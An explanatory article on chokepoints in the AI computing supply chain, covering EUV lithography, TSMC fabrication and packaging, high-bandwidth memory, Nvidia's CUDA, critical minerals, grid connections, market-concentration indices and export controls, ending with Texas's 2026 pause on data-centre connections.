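# Chokepoints in AI infrastructure and the power they give to control access to computing

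## What is a chokepoint in AI computing?

A chokepoint in AI computing is a step in the supply of computing power that meets three conditions: a disproportionate share of supply must pass through it, no substitute is available soon, and someone has the authority to open or close it to particular users. Developers train and run the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of accelerators, which are chips designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI, and the supply of these chips depends on a few companies and governments. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips. China refines almost all of the world's gallium, a metal that some chips need, and the US government decides which foreign buyers may have the best American accelerators. Governments have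 closed several of these chokepoints to their rivals in recent years, and researchers have proposed using them to make AI developers follow safety rules.

### The three tests

Some people use the word more loosely. In *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, Wood (2026) defines a chokepoint as a concentrated point of passage or dependency whose disruption does damage well beyond its own location or sector, and includes drought and water scarcity among modern examples. Edward Fishman, a Columbia University researcher who wrote a book on economic warfare, told Aberdeen Investments that chokepoints are parts of the world economy where one country is dominant and there are few or no substitutes. Drought fits Wood's definition but not Fishman's, since no country can impose it on a chosen enemy. Fishman's definition better fits the question of who gets to use computing power, though a company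 can also control a chokepoint.

The share of supply that passes through a step depends heavily on where one draws the step's boundary. AI models look competitive when treated as a single market. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, no provider handled as much as a fifth of the traffic in July 2026, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Further up the same supply chain, TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and memory chips into one working accelerator. Akimitsu's rule is to draw the boundary where substitution becomes hard, because a high share inside that boundary means buyers have no real alternative.

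*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a framework for governments from the Tony Blair Institute, judges a country's exposure by the concentration of supply, the availability of substitutes, the cost of switching and the time that replacement takes. It gives British reliance on American cloud computing as an example of high exposure, since Amazon and Microsoft take 70 to 80% of the revenue and fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. It finds less exposure among users of AI models, who can often swap one company's model for another's through intermediary software. Exposure also depends on how good the substitute is. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips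 without them, though significantly less efficiently. A poor substitute or a large stockpile weakens the power of whoever controls a chokepoint but does not end it.

The requirement of authority comes mainly from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), in which the American political scientists Farrell and Newman argued that a state needs both jurisdiction over a hub and domestic institutions capable of using it. The company that owns a step may not have authority over it. ASML sells the EUV machines, but Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* recounts how export controls have kept them from Chinese buyers since 2019. A general shortage of skilled engineers slows everyone down, but it doesn't meet this requirement because there is no particular place where anyone could shut off the supply.

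An EUV machine is a physical chokepoint, a piece of equipment that a chipmaker either has or lacks. The Strait of Hormuz is a logistical one. Oil equal to roughly a fifth of world consumption went through it in 2023, along with about a fifth of the trade in liquefied natural gas, and Wood notes that the pipelines around it can carry only part of the flow. A third kind is regulatory, which a government can close with a signature instead of the force needed to close a strait. The main example in AI is the American export licence, a government permission to send a controlled good abroad. The office that issues these licences doesn't handle any chips, but after Washington tightened the rules, Nvidia could no longer ship its A100 and H100 accelerators to Chinese customers.

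### Bottlenecks, monopolies and single points of failure

A bottleneck limits the total supply available to everyone, whether or not anybody can use it to turn a particular user away. Electricity connections are the clearest example in AI. Akimitsu reports that a new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from under two years in 2008, and the delay holds back every company that wants to build a data centre. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes a similar shortage in West London, where data centres helped to exhaust the local grid's capacity. Applicants there received connections in order of arrival, and from 2022 some housing developers heard that they might wait until 2037, although nobody had singled out housing. Such a queue starts to become a chokepoint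 once an official is allowed to reorder it.

A monopoly is a market with a single seller, and the usual worry is that the seller will charge high prices. ASML has a monopoly in EUV machines. A market with several sellers can also be a chokepoint if governments can control who they sell to. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all sell high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an accelerator, but governments with authority over all three could still cut off supply to a chosen country. Similarly, the refiners of a metal may compete hard with each other but all need licenses from the same office.

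For many inputs a higher price would hardly matter anyway. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics:

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

When the price of an input rises, the cost of the product rises in proportion to that input's share of the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip. A 10% rise in the price of gallium would then raise the cost of the chip by about 0.01%, too little to matter much. But if the maker cannot get any gallium, it cannot produce the chip at any price.

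A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops the whole system, such as the one substation that powers an entire training cluster. The breakdown can happen without anyone deciding to cause it. In 2008 a ship's anchor severed two submarine cables off Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia, which Farrell and Newman cite to show how much traffic depends on a few links. Taiwan is both a single point of failure and a chokepoint because, by Akimitsu's figures, 92% of leading-edge chip fabrication takes place there. A severe earthquake would cut off every buyer, but someone would have to give an order to cut off one country and spare the rest.

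### From quartz to a rented hour of computing

The supply chain for a single accelerator shows where such control can arise. Smelters turn quartz into silicon, and wafer makers turn purified silicon into thin discs. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits with specialised software. TSMC then makes the logic chip by building those circuits on the wafer in layers, using ASML's machines to print the finest patterns. Memory makers supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the logic chip, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working accelerator. Server builders mount several accelerators, often eight, in one machine. A data centre houses thousands of these machines and provides their electricity, cooling and network connections. Finally, a cloud provider rents out the chips by the hour to customers, who send them instructions over the network.

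The end of the chain is much bulkier than the beginning. An eight-accelerator Nvidia server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking.

Describing the AI supply chain as a straight line from quartz to customer simplifies it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations, many of which play several roles at once. A cloud provider may also train its own models and sell applications that compete with those of the customers who rent its chips. The map leaves out private deals and is densest around the large model developers, so an obscure supplier of materials could matter more than its place on the map suggests.

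Control works differently at different points in the supply chain. A chip seller can refuse a customer only before delivery. A cloud provider keeps the hardware, so it can cut a customer off in the middle of a job. Denying a chipmaker a lithography machine takes years to have its full effect, but it affects every chip the machine would have printed.

### Why hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms

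AI development needs computing power (compute), data, algorithms, and people who know how to combine them. Sastry and colleagues say that compute appeals to policymakers because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size. One can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and its builder needs permits and an allocation of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Most such buildings are visible in satellite images, but the images do not show what the computers inside are doing. To tell AI training from ordinary cloud work, an inspector would need the owner's records, which raises privacy problems.

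Hardware is excludable because whoever possesses a chip can disconnect it, and because two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Data and algorithms can be kept secret, but once they are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is comparatively easy to quantify. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a measurable speed, memory and bandwidth. Nobody has an equally good measure of a research team's talent. The concentrated supply chain strengthens the other three properties, because a government that wants to count or withhold advanced chips has only a few companies to deal with.

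The table gives the ratings that Sastry and colleagues assigned in 2024. They are expert judgements and not measurements.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

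The "high" rating for the concentration of trained models may already be out of date, because Akimitsu found usage spread widely in 2026, although his figures come from one routing platform. The low detectability of a trained model is a more serious problem. Running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training does, and a group that has stolen or downloaded a model could hide that many quite easily. Control of compute is therefore most effective at restricting the training of large models and the serving of them to very many users. Control over training would weaken if developers learned to spread a training run across many small sites, which Sastry and colleagues concede is possible.

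### Where the term comes from

"Chokepoint" was originally a geographical term. Armies and merchants had to go through certain straits and mountain passes, and whoever held one could stop them or make them pay. Communication networks later created chokepoints that did not depend on narrow terrain. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly over the communications that supported international trade and planned to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany tried to escape British control of the submarine cables by developing wireless communication.

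Farrell and Newman take both episodes from historians as precedents for what they named the "chokepoint effect", a privileged state's capacity to limit or penalise other parties' use of a hub. They paired it with a "panopticon effect", the capacity to watch what passes through the hub. Fishman regards economic chokepoints as new this century, though the British plans suggest that at least the idea is older. He told Lawfare that a US Treasury official can now put a foreign country under economic pressure by signing a document.

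Chinese writers approached the subject as the party that might be cut off. In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, ran a series on 35 technologies that China imported from the United States, Japan and Europe, and on what would happen if supplies stopped. The usual Chinese phrase is 卡脖子 (qia bozi), roughly "to seize by the neck", which is translated as "stranglehold" or "chokepoint". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew attention to one awkward explanation in the series, that Chinese companies often preferred foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. In September 2020 Xi Jinping told scientists that China relied on imports for some critical devices, components and raw materials. The phrase now also applies to China's power over others, since, as the newsletter theasymmetric points out, China can threaten to withhold materials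 and technology too.

### Denial of a rival and enforcement of a common rule

Denial means refusing a chosen user a good or service that others may still buy. The US ban on selling A100 and H100 accelerators to Chinese customers is an example, because it is based on who the buyer is, and a Chinese company cannot become eligible by behaving well.

The same control can also enforce a common rule if the controller withholds access from anyone who doesn't comply. In Ireland, where data centres accounted for 22% of electricity demand in 2024, the regulator now requires every new data centre to provide generation or storage to match the maximum power it asks to draw, as Marciniak reports. Sastry and colleagues discuss comparable conditions for AI, such as requiring developers and cloud providers to report the computing power they use for training.

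In practice, a common rule can be hard to distinguish from denial, since a government can write a rule in general terms that only its rival will fail. But a company subject to a common rule can comply, and may find that cheaper than evading it. A country under denial has no way to comply unless the denial comes with a demand it can meet, so it has a strong reason to evade the control or build its own supply. To enforce a common rule, the controller must also be willing to close the chokepoint to its own companies and allies when they break the rule.

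## Which steps in making AI chips depend on one or a few suppliers?

Four steps in making an AI accelerator each depend entirely or mostly on one company. ASML builds every EUV machine, TSMC makes most leading-edge logic chips and does most advanced packaging, and Nvidia designs most accelerators. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory, and three others sell most chip-design software. Blank wafers and the other machines in a chip factory come from slightly larger groups of suppliers.

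### How economists measure concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the share of supplier i, written as a fraction. A monopolist has a share of 1, so the index is 10,000, while ten equal suppliers give 1,000. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. A company with 90% of a market contributes 10,000 × 0.9² = 8,100. If a single rival holds the other 10%, it adds 100 points, while ten rivals with 1% each add 10 points in total.

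Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the largest firm has about 57% of the market and two others have about 22% and 21%. The index is therefore 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174, the same concentration as about 2.4 equal firms. US antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, which corresponds to about 5.6 equal firms.

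Akimitsu put the layers of the AI supply chain on this scale, with figures as of July 2026:

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
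| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | not calculated | |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | not calculated | |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (five firms) | not calculated | |
| Chip factory equipment | 70% (five firms) | not calculated | |

The table comes from a preprint by one economist. Most of its chip figures are estimates from market trackers such as TrendForce and Counterpoint Research, and they can change from quarter to quarter. The figure for models comes from one routing platform, OpenRouter, and doesn't cover customers who buy directly from a developer. Akimitsu also leaves small suppliers out of the sum when his source reports them only as a group, so his indices are lower bounds. This hardly matters where one company dominates. In packaging, for example, the missing 10%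 could add at most 100 points.

### Design software, wafers and factory tools

An advanced accelerator contains tens of billions of transistors, far too many to lay out by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to arrange the circuits, simulate them and check the design for errors before manufacturing. The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a paper for competition authorities, lists Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens as the three largest sellers. If the three hold 31, 30 and 13% of the market, the squares of their shares add up to 2,030, which matches Akimitsu's index. The remaining 26% of the market could then add at most 338 points, because no other seller can be larger than the third.

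Design software is hard to replace because it has to match the manufacturing process of the factory that will make the chip. Each chipmaker releases a development kit describing what its process can and can't produce, and the OECD notes that the software companies work with the makers of these kits to develop their tools. A newcomer would need the chipmakers' cooperation as well as good programmers. It would also have to persuade customers to trust a new tool with designs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This would probably take years, because it would have to prove its software on real chips and keep up with new processes.

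The factory starts with a blank silicon wafer. Five firms supply 90% of these wafers, and another five have 70% of the market for the machines that process them. Akimitsu gives no Herfindahl-Hirschman index for either market, but these shares imply a score of at least 1,620 for wafers and 980 for the machines. Those minimums assume that the five firms in each group are equal in size, and the true scores are higher if they are not.

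The equipment figure is also misleading, because it covers machines that do different jobs. Some deposit thin films on the wafer, others etch part of the film away, and others inspect the result. An etching machine is no use to a factory that lacks a printing machine. The market also includes EUV lithography machines, which only one company sells, so it is less open than it seems. A new supplier of wafers or machines also has to qualify, which means the chipmaker tests its product on the production line to make sure it doesn't reduce the yield, the proportion of chips that work. TSMC plans new capacity with its existing toolmakers well in advance, which gives them another advantage over new suppliers.

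### Why ASML has no competitor in EUV

A lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, and EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the light used in the most advanced older machines. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to keep the light in a vacuum and steer it with extremely smooth mirrors.

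Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines, but the OECD reports that neither has managed to produce a working EUV system for sale. Part of ASML's advantage comes from its suppliers. It bought the companies that provided its light sources and a technology for detecting errors in the beam, and it owns 24.9% of the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics. A rival would have to recreate these suppliers or find others. ASML took decades to develop EUV. A competitor might need less time now that the method is known to work, but it would still have to make the light source, mirrors and controls work together reliably enough for a factory that runs day and night.

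Chipmakers depend on ASML even when they delay buying its newest machines. These machines, called High-NA EUV, gather light from a wider range of angles to print finer patterns. TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that TSMC would start to use them in 2030, when he expects the technology to be mature and affordable enough for mass production. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a report of the call for a Chinese financial news site, adds that Wei denied this would put TSMC at a disadvantage to competitors that adopt the machines sooner. TSMC plans to start volume production of its next generation of chips in 2028, evidently without High-NA. Being able to wait gives TSMC some room to bargain over the price of the new machines, but ASML also makes the older EUV machines that TSMC will use in the meantime.

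### How TSMC keeps its lead in fabrication

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It had more than 60% of all foundry business in 2024 and about 90% for the most advanced chips, according to the OECD. Its share may be even higher for AI accelerators, since TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of them worldwide used its technology. Company claims like this deserve some scepticism, but outside observers say much the same. An analyst at the trading platform eToro, quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), said in October 2026 that every leading AI chip still went through TSMC's factories.

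Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue from 7-nanometre and newer processes. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of its total revenue that quarter. These figures are consistent with a dominant position but can't prove one, because calculating TSMC's market share would also require an estimate of other companies' sales.

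One reason TSMC lacks rivals is the cost of factories and equipment. It plans to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on them in 2026, 70 to 80% of it on advanced processes, its finance chief said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A competitor would have to spend on a similar scale before it had customers to fill its factories. TSMC can spread its costs over many customers and several generations of chips. For example, when demand moves from its 5-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre process, it converts some of the old equipment instead of leaving it idle.

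The other reason is accumulated experience. Wei said on the same call that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years, and that "There are no shortcuts." The process he had in mind, A14, was already giving yields close to 90% on a test memory chip, two years before planned volume production in 2028. TSMC needs that long even with all its earlier processes to build on, so a company without that experience would probably take longer.

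Wei has an interest in making competition look hopeless, but a well-funded potential competitor has started talking to TSMC. Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are planning a chip factory called Terafab, and 张 reports that TSMC is discussing whether it could use the capacity. The two sides had not reached an agreement by October 2026. Wei said that various kinds of cooperation were possible but that TSMC would have to operate the plant, which suggests that he considers TSMC's know-how harder to obtain than buildings and machines.

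Samsung and Intel already make advanced chips, so customers don't have to wait for a newcomer. Samsung has won orders for custom chips designed by large technology companies. Intel fell behind, but the OECD cites a report that it has begun large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States. A customer that switches to either company has to adapt its design to a different process and test the new chips, with no guarantee of good yields. Switching is much quicker than founding a new chipmaker, but it doesn't help during a sudden cutoff unless the customer has already prepared.

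The claim that Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge logic chips needs updating. Akimitsu gives it as a 2025 market figure but takes it from a 2021 report on the chip supply chain. Since then TSMC has expanded abroad. It has finished building its second factory in Arizona, is installing equipment, and expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese news outlet's summary of TSMC's October investor call. TSMC is also adding 3-nanometre factories in Arizona and Japan.

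Even so, most of the new capacity will be in Taiwan. TSMC plans 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging there over the next several years, and only five or six abroad. It is ramping up its newest process, 2-nanometre, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, both in Taiwan. Manufacturing abroad also costs more, and TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. Taiwan very likely still makes a large majority of leading-edge chips, but the data behind the 92% figure are too old to give an exact share today.

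### Memory and packaging

Memory makers build HBM by stacking several memory chips and connecting them vertically. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only suppliers, and all three design and manufacture their memory. The OECD puts SK Hynix's share at over 50%, which is consistent with the 57% in the table.

Memory is an unattractive business for new companies. The OECD explains that companies need very large factories to compete in ordinary memory, and that prices rise and fall sharply, so a new company might open its first factory just as prices collapse. Buyers of ordinary memory can switch suppliers because it follows common industry standards. But new generations of HBM now appear so quickly that the standards have trouble keeping up, and Nvidia has used custom versions, so a supplier has to design memory for a particular accelerator and show that the two work together. An existing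 maker of ordinary memory would have to learn to stack it and then pass these tests. A company starting from nothing would first have to build a memory factory, which takes years.

Accelerators need more difficult packaging than the traditional kind, which was long considered the simple end of the industry. Specialists such as ASE and Amkor cut up finished wafers, put each chip in a protective case and tested it. In TSMC's process for accelerators, CoWoS, the logic chip and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin base with very dense wiring that carries data between them.

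The difficulty grows with the size of the interposer, which engineers measure in reticles. One reticle is the area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. TSMC is mass-producing 5.5-reticle packages with yields above 98% and plans to introduce a 14-reticle version in 2028 with room for up to 20 memory stacks, according to 周 (2026), *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, an article from a Taiwanese investment weekly. Wei said in October that he believed nobody else had reached even five reticles in mass production. A single flaw in a package this large can waste several expensive chips, so customers have good reason to stay with a company whose yields they know.

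TSMC's 90% share of packaging and the resulting index of 8,100 depend a lot on how the market is defined. CoWoS is TSMC's own process, so TSMC will inevitably have nearly all of a market defined as CoWoS. Intel offers an alternative called EMIB, which connects neighbouring chips through small silicon bridges. Including it would probably lower TSMC's share, although the OECD found less public information about market shares in packaging than in other steps. 聯合新聞網 reports that Wei told investors CoWoS remained customers' first choice, but admitted that competitors' offers were attractive under some cost conditions.

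Designers plan the whole accelerator around its package, so they can't easily switch to Intel in the middle of a product's life. However, new accelerators appear every one or two years, and designers can choose another supplier for each new design. Switching suppliers may therefore be easier than the HHI for advanced packaging suggests, provided that Intel can deliver enough large packages.

### How Nvidia's software protects its chips

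One firm dominates the design of accelerators, although many others have tried to enter. Akimitsu gives the leading firm's share as 86%, which alone would contribute 7,396 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, much more than the total for HBM. AMD sells rival chips, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have designed their own, and several start-ups are developing specialised ones. Design should be one of the easier steps to enter because it requires no factory, though it still takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars.

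Software is the main reason other chip designers struggle to compete with Nvidia. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of accelerator that Nvidia sells, does useful work only if software divides a calculation into thousands of parallel parts and moves the data efficiently. Nvidia created CUDA to do this for its own chips. As more developers used CUDA, they wrote more tools for it, which attracted still more developers, and the OECD now describes it as essentially the industry standard. AMD started later and has struggled to catch up. A new designer can hire TSMC to make its chips, but it would still lack a large community of programmers experienced in using them.

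Buyers who want to leave Nvidia may also have signed multi-year contracts with minimum purchases. The OECD notes that changing suppliers can mean rearranging a data centre and modifying its cooling and power systems, because the industry has few common equipment standards. Nvidia's challengers jointly develop open-source software, which they hope will attract enough users to compete with CUDA.

Software lock-in is weakest for the largest buyers, who can afford to write their own programs. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with the chip company Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators of its own design, and it also agreed to buy GPUs from AMD. A smaller company that depends on ready-made CUDA tools has fewer options. A new chip designer therefore needs a few years to develop a chip and possibly much longer to win over ordinary customers.

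Estimates of Nvidia's share differ. In his text, Akimitsu attributes the 86% to the same 2021 report as the Taiwanese figure, but in the notes to his table he attributes it to analysts' estimates. The OECD's 2025 paper puts Nvidia's share of the market for GPUs used in AI at over 80%, and the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) cites an estimate of 90% of the GPU market in 2023. None of the three is a share of all AI computing. Google and Amazon generally rent out their own chips through their clouds instead of selling them, so chip sales figures exclude those chips and overstate Nvidia's share of the computing power in use.

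More competition among chip designers gives buyers more choice of accelerators but doesn't add places to make them. If AMD, Google and OpenAI took half of Nvidia's customers, most of the new accelerators would still need a factory like TSMC's, advanced packaging, and memory from one of the same three suppliers.

### Does concentration rise toward the raw materials?

Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration increases from the final user toward the raw inputs. His index rises from 1,150 for models and 1,410 for cloud services to 4,174 for memory, 8,100 for packaging and 10,000 for EUV machines, and several refined minerals also score above 8,000. He argues that people who worry about competition in AI have mostly looked at models, the least concentrated part of the chain. He also points out that antitrust agencies have little influence over the more concentrated parts. They can stop two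 cloud companies from merging but can't create a second maker of EUV machines, so governments that want to change these markets use export controls and subsidies instead.

The broad contrast between services and hardware is convincing. The steady rise is less so, because design software comes before fabrication in the chain but scores only 2,030, far below the minimum of 7,396 for finished accelerators. The cloud figure is also uncertain. The OECD cites an estimate that the three largest providers had 74% of the market in 2023, compared with Akimitsu's 63% for 2025. Three equal firms sharing 74% would alone score about 1,825, just above the level that US agencies call highly concentrated. Both estimates cover cloud computing in general, including ordinary storage and websites, so neither measures concentration in accelerator rental.

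Akimitsu also compares companies with countries. His figures for models and cloud count each firm as a separate supplier, while his figures for minerals count all the refiners in China as one. That makes sense if a government can control all of its refiners together, but a fair comparison would then group firms by country at every other step too.

### Many firms in two countries

Frontier AI models look much more concentrated when counted by country than by developer. Counted by developer, they have a concentration index of only about 490, equivalent to some 20 equal developers. Counted by country, the index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample and American ones released 68, which gives an index of about 4,000 to 4,150 for that year. The increase from 2025 to 2026 may be exaggerated because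 the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July.

Other evidence also shows that customers can choose among many developers, but nearly all the best ones are subject to one of two governments. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from 2 to 8 over about three years. The great majority of leading models still came from the United States or China. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 and American models for 33%. Those shares alone would give a country index of about 5,450.

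Counting companies by country also raises the index for memory, from 4,174 to about 6,600, because two of the three makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean and together have nearly 80% of the market. The three largest cloud providers are all American, and their combined 63% share contributes 3,969 points, almost three times Akimitsu's index for the whole cloud market. If Cadence and Synopsys have 31% and 30% of the market for design software, American companies contribute at least 3,721 points there. When every market is measured by country, EUV lithography still has the highest score in the table, but models and cloud services no longer look like open markets.

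## Are minerals, electricity and transport routes chokepoints too?

Some refined minerals pass all three tests for a chokepoint. China produces most of the world's supply of them, replacing that supply takes years, and Beijing can refuse an export licence to a chosen buyer. Electricity is mainly a bottleneck because a shortage of grid connections delays every developer in a region, though the officials who approve connections can decide who waits. Armed forces can close a shipping route, but they usually have much less control over which customers run short.

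### Why refining is more concentrated than mining

Akimitsu calculated the HHI of several materials by country. The table compares the deposits in the ground with the mines and the refineries.

| Material | Reserves HHI | Production HHI | Largest producer | Refining HHI | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | Chile (23%) | 2,584 | 48% |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | China (78%) | 8,649 | 93% |
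| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | DR Congo (73%) | 6,241 | 79% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | China (69%) | 8,100 | 90% |
| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | China (79%) | no figure | no figure |
| Silicon metal | none reported | 7,590 | China (87%) | no figure | no figure |
| Gallium | none reported | 9,804 | China (99%) | no figure | no figure |

Reserves are deposits that would be profitable to extract at current prices, so they grow when prices rise. The production figures are estimates for 2025, and most of the refining figures are for 2024. For graphite, cobalt and rare earths, the refining index is the square of China's share alone. Including the other refiners would raise it by no more than 441 points for cobalt, and by less for the other two.

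For minerals with figures on reserves, mining and refining, refining is the most concentrated of the three and reserves are the least. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the metal. A battery maker could buy ore from an Australian mine and still need a Chinese refinery to process it.

Refiners recover traces of gallium from bauxite as a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium. World output in 2025 was only about 909 tonnes. Western plants process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it, and producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. New supply is therefore possible, but not soon enough to help a buyer who loses access this year. China has both the market share and the authority to restrict supply, since it has required licences for gallium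 exports since 2023.

A high index doesn't always make a material a chokepoint for AI. China produces 87% of the world's silicon metal, but other countries still produce about 600,000 tonnes a year. Chipmakers need only a small part of all silicon metal, so a cutoff would probably hurt makers of solar panels and alloys more. Cobalt has a substitute in its main use, batteries. Cobalt-free batteries had more than 55% of the electric-car market in 2025, up from about 10% in 2020. Copper fails the first test because no country mines even a quarter of it and recycling provides about a third of supply.

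Graphite and rare earths are more plausible chokepoints. Battery makers can replace mined graphite with synthetic graphite, but China also makes 91 to 94% of the battery-grade synthetic material. The usual magnet made without rare earths is about a tenth as strong as a neodymium magnet. These materials go mostly into batteries, wind turbines and other equipment that supplies data centres with power. Losing them would slow new construction, but existing data centres would keep running.

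### Why losing gallium is worse than paying more for it

The cost-share rule introduced earlier applies to small rises in an input's price. Such a rise adds to the cost of a product in proportion to θᵢ, the input's share of that cost. The maker can't save much by changing its mix of inputs, because it was already using the cheapest mix.

For a large price rise, suppose the maker can't reduce the amount it uses at all. If the price is r times as high as before, the cost of the product is multiplied by

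1 + θᵢ(r − 1)

At the illustrative 0.1% share of cost used earlier for gallium, a tenfold price rise multiplies the total cost by 1 + 0.001 × 9 = 1.009, an increase of 0.9%. If the price stays the same but the maker can get only half the gallium it needs, it can produce at most half as much. Each dollar's worth of missing gallium then prevents a thousand dollars' worth of production.

Because the cost share is small, a company could also store a year's supply for about 0.1% of its annual production costs, which would give it time to find another source. The danger to accelerators is also less direct than it appears from the formula, because their logic chips are mainly silicon. Gallium is used in components around them, such as some power converters and the lasers in optical links.

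Electricity is different because it is the largest cost of operating an AI model, according to Akimitsu. A price rise therefore matters more, although electricity is still a small share of the total cost once chips are included. For many developers, getting connected to the grid is a more serious problem than price.

### Why electricity slows everyone

Before a large data centre can draw power from the grid, the grid operator has to study whether existing lines and substations can carry the load. If they can't, somebody has to pay for and build upgrades. Power plants go through a similar study before they can supply the grid, and the five-year American wait mentioned earlier applies to them. About 2,600 gigawatts of proposed capacity is waiting in those queues. A data centre can face two delays, one for its own connection and another for the plants that would supply it. New transmission lines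 can take four to eight years.

Equipment shortages add to the wait. Manufacturers build large transformers and gas turbines to order, and buyers often wait years for delivery. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the large gas turbines, so turbines come closer to meeting the concentration test than electricity does. But developers can use smaller turbines, engines or batteries instead, and so far the shortage has mainly caused delays for everyone who wants a power plant, including ordinary utilities.

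Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites a projection of 6.7 to 12% by 2028. The officials who approve grid connections and permits have the power to refuse a particular company, but growing demand does not itself give anyone that power.

### How Texas closed its queue

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators and ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, to audit every data centre seeking a connection and approve no more until they had finished. Large users had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The grid's record demand is about 91 gigawatts. The state's chief utility regulator expects much of the requested load never to arrive, and applicants now have to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, according to Kern's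 *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (2026).

As part of the audit, Abbott required developers to disclose their finances, expected power and water use, plans to limit noise and traffic, and who owned and controlled each project. Any project that failed to meet the requirements "must be denied connection to the Texas grid", he wrote in the letter quoted in POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

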